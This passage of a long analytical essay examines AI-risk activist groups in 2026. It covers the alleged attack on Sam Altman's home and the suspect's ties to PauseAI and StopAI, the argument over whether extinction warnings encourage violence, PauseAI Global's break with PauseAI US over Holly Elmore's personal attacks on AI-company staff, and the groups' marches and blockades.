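Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that included attempted murder, the Associated Press (2026) reported. He also faces federal charges. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best". In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, Rodríguez (2026) reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*. His preliminary hearing was then due on 19 August. The police had also been looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb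 Attack*.

Moreno-Gama had visited both groups' online forums. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence, though moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. It also said he had attended no events and held no role. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is routine with a ban, but PauseAI stopped the deletion when it realised investigators might need the messages.

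Moreno-Gama used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He called AI development "a race to the grave", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. In December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI also urges frightened people to act, so a moderator could not have told from that sentence alone whether he meant a petition or a firebomb.

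StopAI's contact with him was shorter. The group said he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped using the forum several months before the attack.

StopAI also told the public that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism" and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence in what they said and did. The first claim is harder to accept than the second because Reichstadter, though he had not attacked anyone, had used violent language. According to Techdirt, he wrote in September 2024 that if people took precautions in proportion to the danger AGI developers posed, many developers "would have a bullet put through their head".

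PauseAI condemned the attack and argued that peaceful movements make such attacks less likely. Without them, it said, there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody urging restraint. It developed the point in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, which offers "a vision of hope" and rejects the label "doomers". In the article, PauseAI says it avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would help its cause. It did not play down the danger, though, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades. One reader replied that campaigners should "keep emotion out of it", which would contradict PauseAI's older advice to show emotion.

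### The charge that alarm breeds violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, had been worried about StopAI since at least December 2024. She asked then whether the movement was "creating the next Unabomber", meaning Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology. Her case, in her Techdirt article and her comments to Goldman, runs roughly like this:

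1. Campaigners tell their followers that AI will soon kill everyone and that particular companies are to blame.
2. To anyone who believes this, almost any action seems a small price for preventing it.
3. Some followers are young, anxious and looking for purpose, and the stress of expecting an apocalypse makes it harder for them to cope.
4. Sooner or later one of them will turn to violence, even if no campaigner calls for it.
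5. The people who spread the alarm therefore share responsibility.

StopAI's early messages fit the description of campaigners well. Reichstadter said of OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead." PauseAI fits it less well because its rules forbid members from presenting disaster as certain. Weiss-Blatt's example from PauseAI US is a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI" and urges activists to understand how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt acknowledges that Elmore has never advocated violence.

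Many of her most striking quotations express moral blame as well as alarm. A forecast of a deadly hurricane can terrify people without giving them anyone to attack, but calling engineers murderers gives them a target. Her evidence is therefore stronger against accusing people of mass murder than against warning of extinction.

High stakes do not justify violence unless violence would reduce the danger. John Sherman, a podcaster who had interviewed Kirchner, publicly begged him not to hurt anyone because violence "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". But Sherman himself had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk, and the Center for AI Safety parted ways with him earlier in 2025 after the remark came to light, according to Transformer.

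Ellen replies to the charge that most people who expect extinction soon never consider violence. Weiss-Blatt could agree, because she thinks one exception is enough to cause a disaster. They would still disagree about whether the warnings are worth that risk. Weiss-Blatt considers talk of imminent extinction misleading, so she would see little loss in silencing it. If the danger is as large as PauseAI believes, keeping quiet could lead to far more deaths than one attacker could cause. This disagreement is hard to settle without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

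The cases of Kirchner and Moreno-Gama show that the worry is reasonable. Kirchner, a founder of StopAI, allegedly gave up on nonviolence, and Moreno-Gama, who had spent two years on PauseAI's server, is accused of attempted murder. But two cases cannot show how common such violence is, since nobody has counted the frightened people who stayed peaceful. They also provide little evidence about what causes it. Moreno-Gama may have joined the forums because he was already afraid, and his lawyer attributes his behaviour to psychosis. Kirchner helped create StopAI's bleak messages, so he was not simply a follower frightened by others. By Hall's account, he was also frustrated that peaceful protest was achieving so little.

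That frustration fits an explanation from Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who studies anti-technology extremism. He told Goldman that the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after others ignored their concerns about machinery. He distinguished groups that want to destroy technology violently from those that want to regulate or pause it, and thought it wrong to blame attacks on the mere existence of campaigners. Weiss-Blatt accepts that PauseAI is peaceful but thinks its warnings may still radicalise a listener. Lubrano's distinction does not fully answer that concern, but it is a reason not to treat the campaigners as suspects. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* cites researchers who similarly warned that mass surveillance of peaceful protesters could push more people towards violence.

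Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's five co-leaders in 2026, thought the attack made the group's work more important because that work gave people "something other than violence to do". Kirchner had organised nonviolent blockades for more than a year, and this did not prevent the alleged assault. But his colleagues noticed the change in him and called the police, and even City Journal, otherwise hostile to StopAI, gave the group credit for this. Moreno-Gama had only posted on the groups' forums, and neither group reports knowing him well enough to see an attack coming.

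## PauseAI's break with PauseAI US and the marches of 2026

While StopAI was softening its message, PauseAI was moving towards a dispute with PauseAI US. In February 2026 PauseAI still listed Holly Elmore and PauseAI US among its national chapters, although the American organisation was legally separate. By 1 September the international organisation, PauseAI Global, had withdrawn its endorsement of the leaders of PauseAI US. Maxime Fournes, who had worked in deep learning for about ten years and had taken over as PauseAI's chief executive, announced the decision in an email to supporters.

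### Why PauseAI Global withdrew its endorsement

The way Elmore talked about people was one of the main reasons for the break. Fournes wrote that PauseAI endorsed "pointing out harmful actions" but condemned "attacks on people's character". He thought such attacks went against PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence and vilified the people it wanted to "bring to the table". He did not think "personal drama and shaming" could sustain a broad movement. He also believed that the AI safety community was starting to support a pause, and he wanted to make it easy for people to change their minds.

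Fournes objected to a tone of moral blame aimed at a person's character, not to visible anger or frightening forecasts. PauseAI had already called personal attacks unethical in April, after the attack on Sam Altman's home, and in September it applied that principle to Elmore. She had said her tweets represented the worldview of PauseAI US, so PauseAI Global could hardly treat them as private opinions.

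PauseAI Global also had practical reasons to worry about its reputation. In August it had appealed to the AI safety community for money in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes). It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, its funds would run out in October, and it needed $300,000 a year to survive. The appeal described PauseAI US in one line as a separate entity with a different "leadership team and approach". One reader replied that nobody could judge PauseAI Global without knowing its history with the American group. Another thought the public would keep confusing the two until one of them changed its name. After the break, some people suspected that funders who disliked Elmore's attacks had influenced the decision. PauseAI Global did need the money, but this suspicion is a guess about its motives.

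The author Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the idea that the break was petty infighting. He wrote that in PauseAI Global's place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the organisation's name to do it. He did not endorse every reason Fournes had given.

Fournes's appeal to nonviolence drew a lot of criticism, even from people who disliked Elmore's style. Critics said that calling someone untrustworthy is not violence, and that people need to judge each other's character before they can cooperate. One worried that an organisation with this rule would be unable to acknowledge bad faith. A more sympathetic reader thought PauseAI Global was really objecting to a pattern of behaviour by Elmore, and that Fournes chose an overly broad principle because describing the pattern in detail would have looked petty.

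Somebody else suggested a compromise in which PauseAI would state what a company had done, for instance that Anthropic made safety commitments and later dropped them, and leave individual supporters to say what this implied about its chief executive. This would keep the organisation to claims it can check. It would not have settled the dispute with Elmore, because she leads an organisation and says she speaks for it.

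### Elmore's case for blaming people

In early 2024 Elmore hoped protesters could reduce the admiration that AI company staff enjoyed. By late 2025, when she was interviewed for Foom Magazine's *The moral critic of the AI industry*, criticizing those people had become a large part of her public role. In a mid-2026 podcast interview, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Liron Shapira asked her about her quarrels one by one. Shapira was a well-informed critic because he is a member of PauseAI US and shares most of her views about the danger.

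Elmore put the chance of disaster at 50% to 60%, but said that even if disaster were less likely than not, she would still object to company staff imposing an intolerable risk on everyone else. She thought polite criticism failed because they had already heard it. A researcher who was humbly asked whether they had considered the danger would, she expected, say that they had thought about AI safety for ten years before joining Anthropic. She thought an insult might at least make them examine their motives. The benefit of the doubt, she said, "is what the AI industry depends on", because it lets people put off judging dangerous behaviour until it is too late.

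Elmore began what she called her "call-out phase" with Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who published a long essay about his decision to join Anthropic. By her account, he went through all the reasons not to take the job and then took it, and readers congratulated him. She called him a sellout. She thought his arguments against taking the job were worth little if he then took it anyway.

Elmore has been equally harsh about effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. She had been one of its organisers for a decade. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* she wrote that she had mostly stopped posting on its forum after moderators reprimanded her for being upset about "many of you being the problem". In her farewell, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she told effective altruists to be ashamed of their "complicity in bringing about potentially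 world-ending technology". She told Shapira that Anthropic had taken over the movement. Several of Anthropic's leaders came from it, and she believed that the movement's grants for technical safety research mostly trained people who went on to work for AI companies.

She also compared AI developers to the defendants at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried Nazi leaders for crimes that no law had clearly defined when they committed them. She argued that people would want justice if the world narrowly escaped an AI disaster. She told Shapira that she meant proper international trials, without vigilantes, and was not advocating executions. But she thought prison would be just for people who had knowingly put everyone at risk. She said she wanted AI developers to imagine that future and leave their jobs now.

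People still disagreed about the comparison after the break. Some took it as a call for state violence and objected to punishing people under laws passed after the fact. Others answered that societies use trials instead of violence, and that existing laws against reckless endangerment might already apply. Another, strategic objection was that people who expect prison if they lose have every reason to keep fighting. Elmore partly answered this by suggesting that courts could spare those who cooperated, though an employee deciding whether to speak out would have to trust the courts to do so.

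### What the staff know

If building superintelligence soon would endanger everyone, an engineer who helps build it is doing something dangerous. That does not necessarily make the engineer a bad person, because blame usually depends on what someone knows or could have found out.

Elmore answers that employees do know about the risk, since their own companies talk about it. That is a good reply to anyone who claims never to have heard of it. But an engineer can believe both that AI may kill everyone and that working at Anthropic makes this less likely, because less careful people would otherwise lead the race. Elmore calls this "the Anthropic defense" and says that employees invent whatever alternative history justifies the job they want. She is right that the belief is convenient and hard to check, but it could still be true.

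Shapira preferred to look at what the companies do, which anyone can check without guessing at what an employee secretly thinks. He said that if Anthropic's staff sincerely wanted somebody to stop the race, they would be telling the public so all the time. He cited a remark by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, that Wikipedia tries harder to get $25 out of its readers than Anthropic tries to tell people that someone should stop it. Shapira suggested that recruits could insist on the right to say so publicly before accepting a job. As da Rui and Fournes noted, Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, but that falls short of asking to be stopped.

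When the policy analyst Dean Ball joined OpenAI, Elmore said that Anthropic had been his first choice. She told Shapira that Ball privately felt like a phony. Shapira replied that she could not know either of these things and that guessing distracted people from her stronger criticism, that he had taken the job at all. Elmore said she was willing to speculate and that only Ball would know whether she was right. That may be true, but it means nobody else can check her accusations.

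Elmore has been judged this way herself. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she wrote that an error in her description of a protest had led to what she read as an accusation of lying. She said that she had made an unfortunate mistake and tried hard to fix it, and that the accusation had hurt. Her critics want her to make the same distinction between error and dishonesty when she talks about company staff. The cases differ somewhat, because an employee who stays for years has plenty of time to reconsider.

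Elmore's dispute with Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had linked PauseAI's warnings to the attack on Altman's home, raises a similar difficulty. Elmore told Shapira that falsely accusing her of inspiring violence could inspire someone to hurt her, and that she had received some frightening comments. She was pointing out an inconsistency in Weiss-Blatt's position, but by the same reasoning, her own public accusations can endanger the people she names.

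### Lost allies and new recruits

Yudkowsky had fallen out with Elmore before PauseAI Global did. By her account, he compared her treatment of company employees to executing prisoners of war. She answered that she was only using words, from a distance, to make people feel shame about something they were in fact doing. He told her he was afraid of what she would do with power in his movement.

Others had milder reasons for keeping away. One person had hesitated to join PauseAI in Britain because they assumed it endorsed Elmore's approach. A man who works on AI safety said he was tired of her attacks, one of which had compared him to a defender of slavery. He said PauseAI Global and PauseAI US had both refused when he asked them to oppose the attacks.

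Elmore dismisses complaints about her manner. She wrote that there is "no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique" because the people who dislike hearing it are the ones doing wrong. That is true of some of her targets, but not of Fournes or Yudkowsky, who both want to halt the AI race and don't work for AI companies. Her argument also makes her approach impossible to criticise, since any complaint about the delivery becomes evidence of guilt. She did concede to Shapira that she says many things "with more anger than would be necessary".

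PauseAI would have critics even without her. One contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* complained that its activists made policy professionals look bad and used up energy they needed for their own goals. A supporter replied that the professionals were hardly trying to achieve those goals. An attendee at an activists' conference wrote in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* of being pleasantly surprised that PauseAI's strategy and messages were more reasonable than expected. Some people seem to form their impression of PauseAI before they meet anyone from it.

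Elmore's defenders reply that her bluntness attracts people who are tired of professional caution. Shapira said that she gave people like him "permission" to consider ideas they had not dared to think about. Another reader went through her posts after the August appeal and liked much of her writing, especially its independence from effective altruism. A commenter on her farewell to the effective altruists reported giving PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier writing. But in the posts this donor named, she argued for public advocacy and for a pause, so the gift is better evidence for the appeal of her reasoning than for that of her insults.

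These are individual stories, and nobody has counted how many people Elmore attracts and how many she puts off. The two groups may also be different kinds of people. A rude post might alienate an ally at a research institute but attract a volunteer in Ohio who has never heard of effective altruism. Whether that helps PauseAI US depends on what it needs. It now concentrates on getting voters to talk to their representatives, and Elmore has moved from San Francisco to Washington to help, so it may need the volunteer more. PauseAI Global, by contrast, was asking the AI safety community to help it survive.

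### PauseAI Global's new way of talking

PauseAI Global's guide for spokespeople and the August appeal, both from 2026, show how the group wanted to sound instead. The appeal was also a long argument for building a social movement.

Meindertsma thought that people act once they feel the risk emotionally. Da Rui and Fournes put more weight on what other people are doing. They compared a worried politician to someone choosing a restaurant for a date, who is safer picking a crowded but ordinary place because nobody will blame them for following the crowd if the food disappoints. A politician who privately fears AI will likewise keep quiet until enough respectable people have voiced the same fear. They also cited Doug McAdam's 1986 study of volunteers for Freedom Summer, a dangerous American civil rights campaign. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who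 withdrew mainly in having friends who were taking part and experience of organising, not in how strongly they believed. The study cannot show how people come to care, so Meindertsma may still be right about that. But it suggests that a frightened person who knows nobody in the movement probably won't take part.

The guide also advises spokespeople to open with things people have already seen, such as AI writing emails or replacing customer service workers, rather than with science fiction. A 2026 campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", similarly used worries about employment to introduce the risk of catastrophe.

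PauseAI Global has become a little bolder about raising alarm. Its older rules told members not to say that human-level AI would arrive in a given number of years, but one of the guide's main messages is that "we may have less than a decade". The word "may" keeps some of the old caution, and spokespeople are supposed to base the claim on what AI companies and researchers predict: "If they're even half right, we need to act now." The companies' predictions are awkward evidence, since the companies also gain from telling investors that success is near. Da Rui and Fournes went further with potential donors, calling their work "likely decisive to humanity's survival past the next few years".

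They were more careful about blame, but they still assigned it. They sorted companies and governments into those that do not know about the danger, those that feel trapped in the race, and those that are "just reckless" and willing to risk everyone's lives to win. They named nobody in the last group. But calling someone reckless means saying that they know about a serious risk and take it anyway, which judges their mind as well as their actions. Fournes's line between conduct and character is therefore less clear than he made it sound in his email.

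A speaker can support the word "reckless" by pointing to an executive who has warned of extinction and carried on building AI, but no public record could support "phony".

### On the street

In February 2026 PauseAI's British group helped organise a march through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts attendance at about 300 and calls the march the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. The other organisers included Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm AI is already doing, and the two groups turned out in equal numbers. Marching together was an achievement in itself, because people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction have often regarded each other as a distraction.

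The march ended with a citizens' assembly. Da Rui and Fournes reported that people who had come because of present harms arrived at the demand for a pause "of their own accord". This is the organisers' account, and about half the marchers had come with PauseAI, so the others had probably heard the demand several times by then.

Broad alliances also make it harder for PauseAI to keep its message focused on extinction. Replying to the August appeal, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The Australian group accepts them but keeps bringing its conversations with politicians back to extinction.

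PauseAI US also took part in street protest. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that Elmore spoke at a demonstration called Stop the AI Race in spring 2026. She told Shapira, however, that protesting outside companies had become less of a priority, so her group has become less confrontational in the street, even though she has become harsher about individuals online.

StopAI and PauseAI Global now sound more alike than they did in 2024. StopAI has softened its message, and PauseAI Global has broken with PauseAI US for attacking AI company employees. In 2026, the two PauseAI organisations differed more from each other on blaming individuals than either did from StopAI.

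The two groups' tactics remain further apart. Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail in August for blocking OpenAI's doors with StopAI, the same month that da Rui and Fournes described PauseAI's protests as "solution-oriented and mainstream-coded". PauseAI marches to show politicians how many voters care, whereas StopAI's blockades were meant to obstruct a company. The August appeal says that a movement needs radical activists to widen the range of ideas people will consider, but it also lists "violent or illegal factions" attaching themselves to PauseAI as a threat to its legitimacy, and rules out alliances with anyone whose tactics would undermine its aims. StopAI, which breaks the law peacefully, could count as either radical activists or an illegal faction.
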